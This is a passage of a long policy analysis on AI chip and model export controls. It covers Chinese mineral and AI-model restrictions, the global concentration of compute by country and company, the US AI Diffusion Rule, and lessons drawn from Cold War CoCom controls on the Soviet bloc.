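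China also restricts exports. In December 2024 it banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, but its general licensing rules and its ban on exports for American military use still apply, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It widened its controls on rare earths in October 2025 and then paused the new measures, currently until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

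Beijing could defend the mineral ban as retaliation for American chip controls, as many observers saw it, but it could not defend its measures against Japan that way. In February 2026 it barred exporters from supplying 20 Japanese entities with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, on the grounds that the entities strengthened Japan's military. China's Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on Export Control Measures Targeting Japan* (2026) names Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' shipbuilding company among the 20. Washington gives much the same reason for its Entity List as Beijing gave for these measures.

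On 16 October 2026, three months after Xi's speech, China proposed requiring companies to get a licence to export the parameters and core technology of AI models that meet certain thresholds, such as exceeding 2 trillion parameters or ranking in the world's top ten. The Commerce Ministry said that malicious users might otherwise turn the technology against critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. A month later, the United States repealed its own control on exporting model parameters.

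China's conduct does not make its argument about monopoly wrong. A buyer can agree that no single country should have the power to refuse to sell, and still doubt that China would give up that power if it had it.

### Misuse, racing, and the compute each requires

The most serious objection to spreading AI capacity is safety. Each additional country with advanced AI is another place where criminals could steal a model or a government could misuse one. More competitors would also make the race that Amodei fears harder to slow down. Stanford FSI found that such dangers have so far played little part in middle powers' debates about sovereignty, because they see dependence as the more immediate problem.

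Supporters can reply that most countries need compute to run models, which takes far less than training the largest ones. Ereli recommends that middle powers build data centres for running models and not attempt the largest training runs. Sim and colleagues find that Singapore is extremely dependent on foreigners for training models but only moderately dependent for using them, because it can switch between models.

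China's draft controls treat 10²⁶ operations as one mark of a very large training run. If developers achieve 40% of an H100's rated speed, a run of that size would need roughly 32,500 H100s for three months, while a country with 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete it.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of ten H200s. Sixteen chips could run a copy with enough memory left for the computation, and 750 could run more than 40 copies.

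The distinction answers the worry about racing fairly well for small countries, but less well for rich ones. The largest Chinese training runs used only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so several thousand H100s could match them in a few months. Noetra's planned 27,500 chips, each much faster than an H100, could easily handle larger runs. Japan could then train very large models, though it would still be far behind American companies that own many times more chips.

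The distinction helps much less against misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack only needs to run a capable model, and open-weight models already make that possible without the developer's permission. Denying a country chips limits how many copies it can run, but the danger from a single copy depends mainly on which models developers release and how well they protect the others.

Stanford FSI considers a bargain in which the United States guarantees access to its best models in return for safety and security commitments. Buyers could use cheaper models for most purposes and American ones for the few that need them, so fewer countries would have reason to train their own. But many governments do not trust American guarantees, and those with nothing Washington wants could not make the United States keep its promises.

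The safety objection is strongest against the broadest form of the principle, that no country may refuse others the means of making AI. Under that rule, ASML would have to sell its best machines to China, which could then become a far more capable competitor. Brookings proposes only a pool among countries that already cooperate, and says the pool could not match either superpower.

### Exchanging one supplier for another

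A country that buys Chinese technology to escape American control may become dependent on China instead. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees the popularity of China's open models as a rare chance for Beijing to make the world depend on its technology. She sees WAICO as another way to do this.

Although this is a good argument against replacing one supplier with another, it is a weak argument against using both. In the earlier calculations, a second supplier with even a small market share greatly reduced what the first could demand.

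Open-weight models also create a milder dependence than chips or online services. Nobody can take back a model once a user has downloaded it, which is why Chatham House considers foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign closed ones. A supplier can still withhold the next version. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) points out that the October draft leaves Indian businesses unsure about future releases from DeepSeek and Alibaba. They could keep using the old models while they looked for others, so a cut-off would hurt them gradually. Chinese chips offer less protection, because a data centre built on them would need Chinese software and, before long, Chinese replacements.

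### Duplication and its cost

National AI projects can waste money that small countries need for schools and hospitals. Tanner and colleagues warn of data centres that stand half-empty and systems that perform worse than foreign ones. Sim and colleagues note that UKCloud, a British-owned provider, collapsed and that European cloud companies' combined market share fell from about 26% in 2017 to 10%. Fewer than 1% of British cloud customers change provider each year, so a new national service would struggle to win customers.

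Supporters answer that spare capacity is insurance, worth some expense even if it is never needed. This argument is reasonable for a military system or a hospital network, where a cut-off would be disastrous, but much less so for a national chatbot. Sharing the cost would help small countries most, but the poorest countries would find it hardest to arrange. Chatham House's examples of possible partners are European and Gulf states, which have money to pool. A group of low-income countries would still need an outside funder and would be subject to any conditions it set.

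### Governments that repress their citizens

Giving more governments AI capacity does not give it to their people. If every country has an equal right to AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", so do governments that jail their opponents. Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela are among WAICO's founders. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI can become a tool of digital authoritarianism. A repressive government may want local control of AI so that no foreign company can refuse to help with surveillance.

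The distinction between running and training models does not help here, because identifying faces in a crowd or reading intercepted messages takes only a trained model and modest compute. Supporters can fairly reply that American control is not a reliable safeguard either. Washington has approved large chip sales to Gulf monarchies in exchange for investment and political alignment, and Chinese suppliers sell to governments that Washington refuses to supply.

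A middle-power coalition could set its own conditions for access to shared compute. Brookings proposes that members earn access by contributing money, technology or markets, and the coalition could also exclude governments that use AI for repression. Members would then have to refuse some countries, and would collectively hold a smaller version of the power they object to in Washington. They could justify it more easily if they published the standard in advance and let no single member decide who had met it.

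## Whether controls concentrate computing power in a few countries and companies

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, as the middle powers complain, but the United States holds far more than China. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that breaks Epoch AI's figures down by year, puts it at 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

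The United States tightened its chip controls several times in those years, but the controls may not explain the trend. American companies were also outspending everyone else on data centres, and many countries with small shares never needed a licence.

### What the country figures count

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index first published in April 2026, gives a higher figure, placing 90% of the compute needed for frontier AI in the United States and China. CNAS took this figure from data that Epoch AI published in June 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) give about the same figure in *Sovereign by necessity?* and cite CNAS. Both figures therefore come from the same Epoch AI data, which was more than a year old when CNAS last updated its index.

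That measurement covers large computing clusters that researchers could identify. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind it, cautions that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, since many owners rent out capacity online. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about the rest.

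Customs records include shipments that a list of big clusters misses, but they are reliable only if traders declare shipments honestly. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz finds this gap consistent with smuggling (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). If a chip crossed the border unrecorded, a count based on customs data would probably still include it in Malaysia's total.

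Estimates of China's compute vary widely depending on whether they include smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excludes both and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by then (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count all the compute China uses, including chips rented abroad, and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a figure it considers reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

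| What the count includes | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought legally, from Nvidia, AMD or Huawei | about 1 million | 5% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | about 1.7 million | 8% |
| ChinaTalk's total, including chips rented abroad | about 2.8 million | 14% |

The shares assume a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Google's roughly 5 million made up a quarter of it. On the widest count, China has nearly three times as much compute as on the narrowest, but still far less than the United States.

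### Five companies under one law

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The share located in the United States is almost the same, but the two figures cover different sets of chips because these companies also own data centres abroad and other companies own chips in America. The ownership figures rely partly on analysts' estimates of who bought which chips, and they are based on the chips' rated speed, which ignores differences in memory and software.

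The companies that own chips are not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta need much of their own for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

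Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of market shares in per cent, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a score of 1,410 for cloud computing, below the 1,800 threshold American agencies use for a highly concentrated market. Applied to countries, using Epoch AI's shares, the index is at least 72² + 10² = 5,284, slightly more than the score for two equal holders. A customer can switch from Amazon to Google, but both companies are subject to the same export law.

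### What the controls add

Much of this concentration has causes older than the controls, which work because supply was already concentrated. Akimitsu's concentration scores rise steeply further up the supply chain, to 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, and the maximum of 10,000 for the most advanced lithography machines. ASML was already the only maker of those machines in 2022.

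Money is another cause of the concentration. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out state funding, which matters more in China, but the gap is still very large. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the cost of staying at the frontier at least doubles every year, and perhaps more than triples, a pace few investors anywhere can keep up with.

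Electricity and talent explain much less of China's small share of the world's computing power. China leads the United States in energy infrastructure and produces more AI research papers and patents than any other country. If electricity or talent were the main constraint, China would probably have a far larger share.

That leaves capital and access to chips, and some evidence suggests that access matters a great deal. By May 2026, companies with Chinese ties had applied to buy roughly 3.5 million H200s and similar chips, of which BIS approved about a quarter. The applications covered more computing power than ChinaTalk estimates China had from all sources. They overstate real demand, because applying is easy and a company that expects a partial refusal may request more than it needs. Beijing has also discouraged purchases. Even so, China would very likely hold a noticeably larger share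 of computing power without the controls.

The yearly figures cannot show how much the controls increased the American share of computing power. That share hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, when BIS introduced its main chip controls and then tightened them. It jumped in 2025, when the US government interrupted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but American cloud companies were also building on a much larger scale that year.

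### Countries with and without licences

The controls explain much less outside China. Britain, Germany and Japan could buy American chips freely throughout this period, yet *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that these traditional supercomputing powers now play only marginal roles. India was not on the 2023 list of countries that needed licences either, and the Hindi-language news site ABP Live (2026) puts India's share of world compute at 1.6%.

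The United Arab Emirates needed licences, but it still became one of the largest investors in national AI projects. CNAS tracks 185 such projects, all government-backed and outside the United States and China. The Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money. Japan did not need licences, but both countries could afford to spend billions. The totals mix announced plans with money already spent, so they are better evidence of what countries plan to build than of how many chips they have installed.

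Two projects in the index show that a budget can matter much more than a licence. The Abu Dhabi government has a $3.54 billion cloud project with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. South Africa was not on the 2023 list, but the University of Cape Town's grant for a computing centre is about $4.2 million. The university hopes to share the centre with other African universities and expects about 100 users in the first year.

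The number of governments backing such projects rose from 16 in 2023 to 67, plus the European Union, by mid-2026, according to the CNAS (2026) index. However, 40% of the countries in the index support only one project, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90% of the disclosed investment.

Southeast Asia offers a closer comparison. Vietnam was on the 2023 licence list, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not, and those four became top-ten importers of advanced chips. Licensing may well have steered investors away from Vietnam, even though BIS presumed approval for most countries on the list. But Malaysia had other attractions, including cheap electricity and good undersea cables, and it drew large investments from Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google.

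Malaysia also gained from the restrictions on China. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that about 24% of China's compute would come from foreign data centres by the end of the year, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. The controls therefore spread some compute to other countries, at least until the November 2026 rule restricted China's rental of foreign compute.

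Licensing seems to have affected when and on what terms most countries got chips more than whether they could become large holders. A small effect can still matter to a company that loses a contract while waiting for a licence.

### Who would get the chips

While chips are scarce, ending the controls would mostly change who can bid for them and would not increase the supply. CNAS (2026) found in May that chip production had begun to limit new data centres, and demand still exceeded supply in November.

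Suppose factories can make 1,000 chips. American cloud companies have $35 million to spend on them and small buyers around the world have $5 million, so the chips sell for $40,000 each. The cloud companies get 875 and the small buyers get 125. If Chinese companies are then allowed to bid and bring $10 million, the price rises to $50,000. The American companies get 700 chips, the Chinese companies 200 and the small buyers 100. Compute is now less concentrated by country, but the small buyers get a fifth fewer chips than before.

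Lifting a licence requirement on small buyers would help only those that can afford the chips. American academics need no licence to buy chips at home, but CNAS warns that rising prices could make chips unaffordable for them too, and it wants Congress to fund more shared computing for research.

The example assumes that supply is fixed and that chips go to whoever pays most. Over several years, extra demand from China could lead manufacturers to build more factories, and small buyers might then gain from larger output and lower prices. Supply is already growing quickly, but so far demand has grown at least as fast.

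### The Diffusion Rule's map of the world

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to directly control how computing power was distributed worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country but eased the requirement for some, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

Eighteen allies could buy without a licence if the buyer's headquarters and parent company were also in the favoured group. They were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy essentially nothing. Almost everyone else, including Poland, Israel, India and Brazil, fell into a middle group. BIS would presume approval for each of these countries until it reached a national cap of about 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. India had the same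 basic allowance as Iceland. Any single buyer could also receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

The largest cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7% in any other single country. A company with a million chips could therefore place 250,000 outside the United States and those allies, but only 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to reach the limit. The rule also required licences to export the parameters of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, except open-weight models.

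BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from adversaries while letting low-risk sales continue and sharing the benefits of AI broadly. Caps made sense for that purpose because China could get restricted chips through third countries, and the more chips a country imported, the easier it was to hide any that were diverted. The 75% requirement went further, because it would have kept most of the largest operators' compute in friendly countries even if nobody was smuggling chips.

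The European Commission objected the day the rule came out, because 17 of the EU's 27 members were in the middle group. Under European law, a company may ship goods from Germany to Poland as freely as within Germany, but the rule treated the two countries differently. Nvidia called the policy misguided, and Microsoft warned that it would push countries in the middle group towards Chinese suppliers. In *Global Compute and National Security*, written for CNAS, Egan (2025) argued that the caps had clearly shown other governments that the United States was willing and able to control their access to compute. She noted that even close allies were calling for alternatives to American supply.

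The limits would have constrained some countries far more than others. The United States alone received 60–63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, and chips in allied countries also counted towards the 75% floor, so the industry as a whole was probably close to meeting it. The 7% ceiling would have mattered much more in the Gulf. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times the basic allowance for the whole period up to 2027. Under the ceiling, a single operator could have put 500,000 chips in the Emirates only if it had more than 7 million worldwide. The rule would have reserved most compute for the United States and its allies, but divided the rest more evenly than the market or the later deals did.

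The caps never took effect. Days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The older licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East remained, according to a second summary on Mondaq. BIS also warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The warning put pressure on countries that might have turned to China for chips.

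Without the caps, the American share of new compute supply rose from about 72% in 2025 to 78% in early 2026. This doesn't show how the rule would have worked, but it fits the view that money and scarce supply matter more than licences for most countries.

### Power inside the United States

Licensing can also favour large companies over small ones. Checking customers, securing sites and reporting to BIS cost much the same whether an operator has a thousand chips abroad or a hundred thousand. If this work costs $3 million a year, it adds 3% to the costs of a company that spends $100 million a year, but only 0.03% for one that spends $10 billion. The Diffusion Rule's general authorisation would have widened this gap, because its percentage limits would have let only companies with very large stocks of chips at home place many abroad.

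Export licensing probably contributed little to the rise in the five largest owners' share of computing power from 63% to 71%. Most of their chips are in the United States and so need no export licence, and about four-fifths of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself. These companies have an advantage mainly because they can spend more money. Licensing adds to that advantage when they compete with smaller firms for foreign customers.

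The controls do more to increase the power of the executive branch. An official who can approve, delay or refuse a company's exports has leverage over that company in other matters. The clearest example is Nvidia's agreement to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restrictions on AI models like Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable software. Anthropic had already limited who could use Mythos when the government put export controls on it and its public version in June. The article also notes that the government tightened control after a public dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, which raised the suspicion that officials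 could use safety rules to discipline a company.

The timing alone does not prove that they did. A newly discovered way around the model's safeguards gave the government a genuine security reason to act, and the article concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. But it objects that restricting access gains little time, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months. That objection is much weaker for chips, which can't be downloaded like open-weight models.

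Defenders of the controls can reply that security officials need some discretion. When BIS published an exact technical limit in 2022, Nvidia designed chips to fall just below it. Smugglers can also plan around fixed rules, and the best evidence against a buyer may be secret intelligence that officials cannot show the applicant.

This is a good reason to let officials judge individual buyers, but it does not justify asking a company for a share of its revenue. Congress could require BIS to decide within a deadline, give reasons where secrecy allows, and report its decisions to a committee that can see the secret evidence. Courts offer little protection now, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. The Diffusion Rule published its caps and percentages, so a company could work out in advance much of what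 it would be allowed to do. The later agreements with individual governments leave more to the discretion of the officials who negotiate them.

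## What Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc achieved

The United States has tried before to keep a rival superpower behind by withholding technology. From 1949 to 1994, it used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree with Japan and most of NATO on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union stayed behind in electronics throughout, though CoCom was only one possible reason.

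### A committee without a treaty

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members and eventually had 17. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, by the Office of Technology Assessment (1979), a research office of the US Congress, describes three lists, one for munitions, one for nuclear materials and reactors, and an industrial list for civilian goods with military potential, such as computers and jet engines. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. Members could sell some goods on it only with the whole committee's permission, others only in limited quantities, and the rest if they monitored how the buyer used them.

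Every decision had to be unanimous, so any member could keep an item off the lists or block another member's sale of an embargoed item. Members rarely blocked sales. In 1977 the committee considered 1,087 requests for exceptions and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. About two-fifths of the requests also came from American companies, largely because they led the world in computers.

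CoCom had no legal force and could not punish anyone. Several European governments initially doubted that the embargo was legal, and a treaty would have required them to defend it in parliaments, some of which had large Communist parties. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because France and others would refuse to acknowledge it publicly.

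American aid kept the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. Under the Battle Act, Washington could stop aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. It never did, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, so the allies had less to lose by disagreeing with Washington.

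The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. They keep a common list of sensitive goods, but the list does not target particular countries, and each government decides for itself what to sell. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, Texas National Security Review, 2025) describes the arrangement as essentially a forum for exchanging information. The most advanced lithography machines are on the list, but the listing does not oblige the Netherlands to keep them from China. Washington has built its chip controls outside the arrangement.

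### How far behind the Soviet Union was

Lind and Mastanduno report three assessments of CoCom's effect. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. In 1982 the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

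Other official figures are hard to reconcile with Mountain's. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, put the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years by 1985. William Casey, the CIA's director, gave similar numbers in *Technology for Peace* (1984). If the lead was about ten years in 1975, it can hardly have been two to five years in 1978, unless the officials were measuring different things.

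The size of the American lead over the Soviet Union in computing depended heavily on the device. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put it at three years or more for computers' internal memory and more than ten for high-performance magnetic storage. Officials had a reason to stress Soviet gains, since they were arguing for stricter enforcement.

The Defense Department's figures show the Soviets going from about 11 years behind the West to about five in a decade. The department attributed most of this gain to Western chipmaking equipment. Soviet buyers and smugglers had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of it since the early 1970s.

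### How the technology got through

Soviet weapons designers sent requests for Western technology to the Military Industrial Commission, which passed them to the intelligence services and trade officials with a budget for each item. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the commission set aside about half a billion roubles (roughly $1.4 billion) a year for this in the late 1970s. By the early 1980s it was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year, and its collectors filled about a third of them.

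Soviet engineers copied many of the chips they obtained. Their version of Intel's 8080A processor kept the equivalent of the American part number. Private traders supplied much of the equipment. Richard Mueller, a West German, at one time controlled more than 75 companies across Europe and the United States, and in 1983 he tried to smuggle seven large American computers to the Soviet Union. West German and Swedish customs officers seized several of the computers. American officials knew of more than 300 firms in over 30 countries doing similar work.

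The Soviet Union bought other important technology legally. In the 1970s the Nixon administration allowed an American company to sell the Soviets machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which missile guidance systems need. A few of these machines could supply all the bearings that Soviet missile designers required, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). Shipbuilders in Japan and in Sweden, which was not in CoCom, each sold the Soviet Union a huge floating dry dock, and the Soviet navy took both.

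### A poor user of foreign technology

The Soviet Union might have lagged behind the West even if it could have bought whatever it wanted. Its chemical industry took 6.7 years to get from the first enquiry about a Western plant to production, compared with 3.1 to 3.8 years in the West, according to the CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984). Factory managers earned rewards for meeting output targets, so they disliked stopping work to install new machines. They also paid almost nothing for capital, so leaving an expensive machine idle cost them little. In one comparison, American companies had put 66% of their inventions into use within two years, compared with 23% for Soviet enterprises.

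These failings make all three judgements of CoCom uncertain. Some of Mountain's two-to-five-year lead would have existed under free trade. The CIA blamed weak enforcement for Soviet catching up, but that also depended on Soviet research and on how well Soviet factories used the technology they obtained. Hanson could not observe a Soviet Union with free access to Western electronics, so "probably" may be the strongest conclusion anyone can reach.

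The inefficiency explains less of the military gap than of the civilian one. The CIA found that the Soviets usually gave imports for defence and energy projects special treatment and put them into use promptly. The chemical industry bought Western equipment for about 20 years and stayed dependent on it. In microelectronics, which had military priority, the gap roughly halved once enough equipment arrived. The two industries differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that restrictions mattered most where the Soviet leadership was determined to use the technology.

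The Soviet chemical industry also supports the argument that sales can keep a buyer dependent. The industry kept importing equipment, and Soviet machine builders made only limited progress in producing it.

In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, privately told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American weapons "for a generation or two". *Cold War Computer Arms Race* recounts the conversation, in which Ogarkov said that modern military power depended on technology, and technology on computers. His pessimism is a useful check on American warnings from the same years, although Gelb did not publish his recollection until 1992.

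### Milling machines for quieter submarines

In 1987 American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had much more advanced propellers than before, which made the submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track. Investigators traced the improvement to a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba Machine of Japan had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets large milling machines that could shape propeller blades very precisely, with computer controls supplied by Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company.

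Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment. French officials later said that those machines were only "slightly above" the permitted limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". A company that follows the rules while its competitors break them loses the sale without protecting anyone, so one violation makes the next more likely.

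Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years. These penalties did not recover the milling machines sold to the Soviet Union. Some Soviet submarines had begun to run more quietly before the machines arrived, so the sale was probably not the only cause of the quieter submarines, but it shows how much harm a few production machines might do. Unlike a chip, a milling machine can keep making military equipment for decades.

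### Two quarrels over pipelines

Washington's worst disputes with its allies were over energy. In November 1962 it tried to stop the Soviet Union from completing an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe by cutting off supplies of wide steel pipe. It went through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel signed contracts, but Britain ignored the order, and Italy and Japan also kept selling. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production. Many Europeans suspected that Washington wanted to protect American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil.

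The second quarrel was over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. When Poland's Communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American designs under licence. John Brown, a British engineering company building turbines in Scotland to a General Electric design, could no longer deliver them without breaking American law. The United States now claims similar authority over chips made abroad, under the foreign direct product rule.

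British prime minister Margaret Thatcher said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The French foreign minister called the ban economic warfare on America's own allies. European governments told their companies to ignore it and honour their contracts. Reagan lifted it in November 1982. Lind and Mastanduno judge that the ban left the Soviet Union almost unaffected.

### Do controls always grow?

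Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for today's controls on China: lists of restricted goods grow until they are hard to enforce, some restricted goods get through anyway, and allies come to resent the country leading the effort. They expect all three problems to be worse this time.

CoCom's list does not fit the first lesson well. It grew from 86 embargoed items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, but fell to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976. Counting items is a crude measure because one item can cover a single device or a whole class of machines. But a CIA summary also describes the controls as loosening through 1979, partly because members wanted the trade, before the United States tried to reverse the trend in 1982 and 1983.

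Washington sought to restrict a wider range of technology over time. In 1976 the Bucy Report, a Defense Department study, argued for controlling the know-how to design and make products, and the department then listed 15 broad areas of critical technology. In the 1980s the department fought to keep controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Presidents also used export licences to punish the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan and putting dissidents on trial, which made it hard for companies to plan.

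Allied vetoes seem to have kept CoCom's list shorter than Washington alone would have made it. No ally has a veto over BIS, so the warning applies strongly to chips, though Washington can also loosen controls alone, as it did when it licensed H200 sales to China. A longer list is not necessarily weaker. Controls on personal computers failed because many companies made the machines, but only three leading companies make high-bandwidth memory, and adding it to the list closed a gap.

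### Leaks to a more capable buyer

The narrow supply chain makes some leaks less likely than in CoCom's time. The Soviet Union could equip chip factories with machines from many suppliers, but ASML's best machines have no substitute. They are also enormous and need ASML's engineers to keep them running. Copying chips has become harder too. The Defense Department warned in 1985 that Soviet engineers would soon have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections to copy a chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and anyone who copied the design would still need a factory able to make it.

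Finished chips are much easier to smuggle, and a Chinese company can also rent them abroad or steal designs over the internet, which Soviet agents could not do. But AI requires controlled goods in far larger quantities than most Cold War military projects did. A handful of grinding machines could meet the Soviet missile programme's needs, but that many H100s would be of little use to a company training a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling has still given China the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s, which matters even if it is fewer than China wants.

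China's economy differs from the Soviet one most in how it uses the technology it acquires. Chinese companies drew on Australian research and Californian venture capital to build a solar industry that now supplies 80% of the world's solar cell exports. They compete for customers at home and abroad, which gives them a strong incentive to put new machines to work quickly. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that leaks will help China more than they helped the Soviet Union, and that scarcity may even speed up Chinese innovation.

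The same ability also means that a successful restriction hurts China more. A Chinese company that cannot get a machine loses everything it would have made with it, while denying one to a Soviet factory that would have left it in a crate achieved nothing. Chip controls may therefore have a larger effect in their first years than CoCom's modest one. Over a longer period, a buyer that learns quickly is more likely to build a substitute, and China has far more money to spend on one than the Soviet Union had.

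### Allies with more to lose

CoCom's members did at most 10% of their trade with the Soviet bloc, and most of them feared a Soviet attack. China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It can also retaliate by withholding minerals, and it poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands or Germany. Resentment of the controls is therefore likely to come sooner and be stronger than it was under CoCom.

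Openly defying American controls is harder than it was in 1982, however. European governments could tell their companies to deliver pipeline equipment because those companies could mostly finish the work without further American help. A chipmaker or toolmaker that defied Washington today might lose American software, parts and maintenance that it cannot replace. American officials have already used the possibility of such measures to press the Dutch and Japanese governments.

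Companies that cannot defy the rules may remove American technology from their products so that the rules no longer apply. Lind and Mastanduno say this happened with satellites after export restrictions encouraged foreign manufacturers to avoid American parts. They say American companies' share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005 as a result. Chipmaking tools would take much longer to redesign, but every allied company that succeeded would permanently weaken American control.

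Some specialists want a new version of CoCom, with common rules for the United States and its allies. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because a formal group would force countries to choose publicly between Washington and Beijing, and some, such as South Korea, might refuse to join. They also fear that Washington would use the group for purposes beyond military security. But a group that decided by unanimous vote, as CoCom did, would give allies a say over which goods to restrict. The Netherlands can now object to a new American rule on ASML's machines but has no vote on it.

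## Whether restrictions hold China back or create a second supplier

China puts new technology to work far faster than the Soviet Union did, so chip controls could hold it back more and also push it harder to build a substitute. Any setback should show in how much computing power Chinese factories can produce and how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. The evidence for a substitute should be what Chinese companies buy instead of Nvidia's chips, and whether buyers in other countries can also get those products.

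### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

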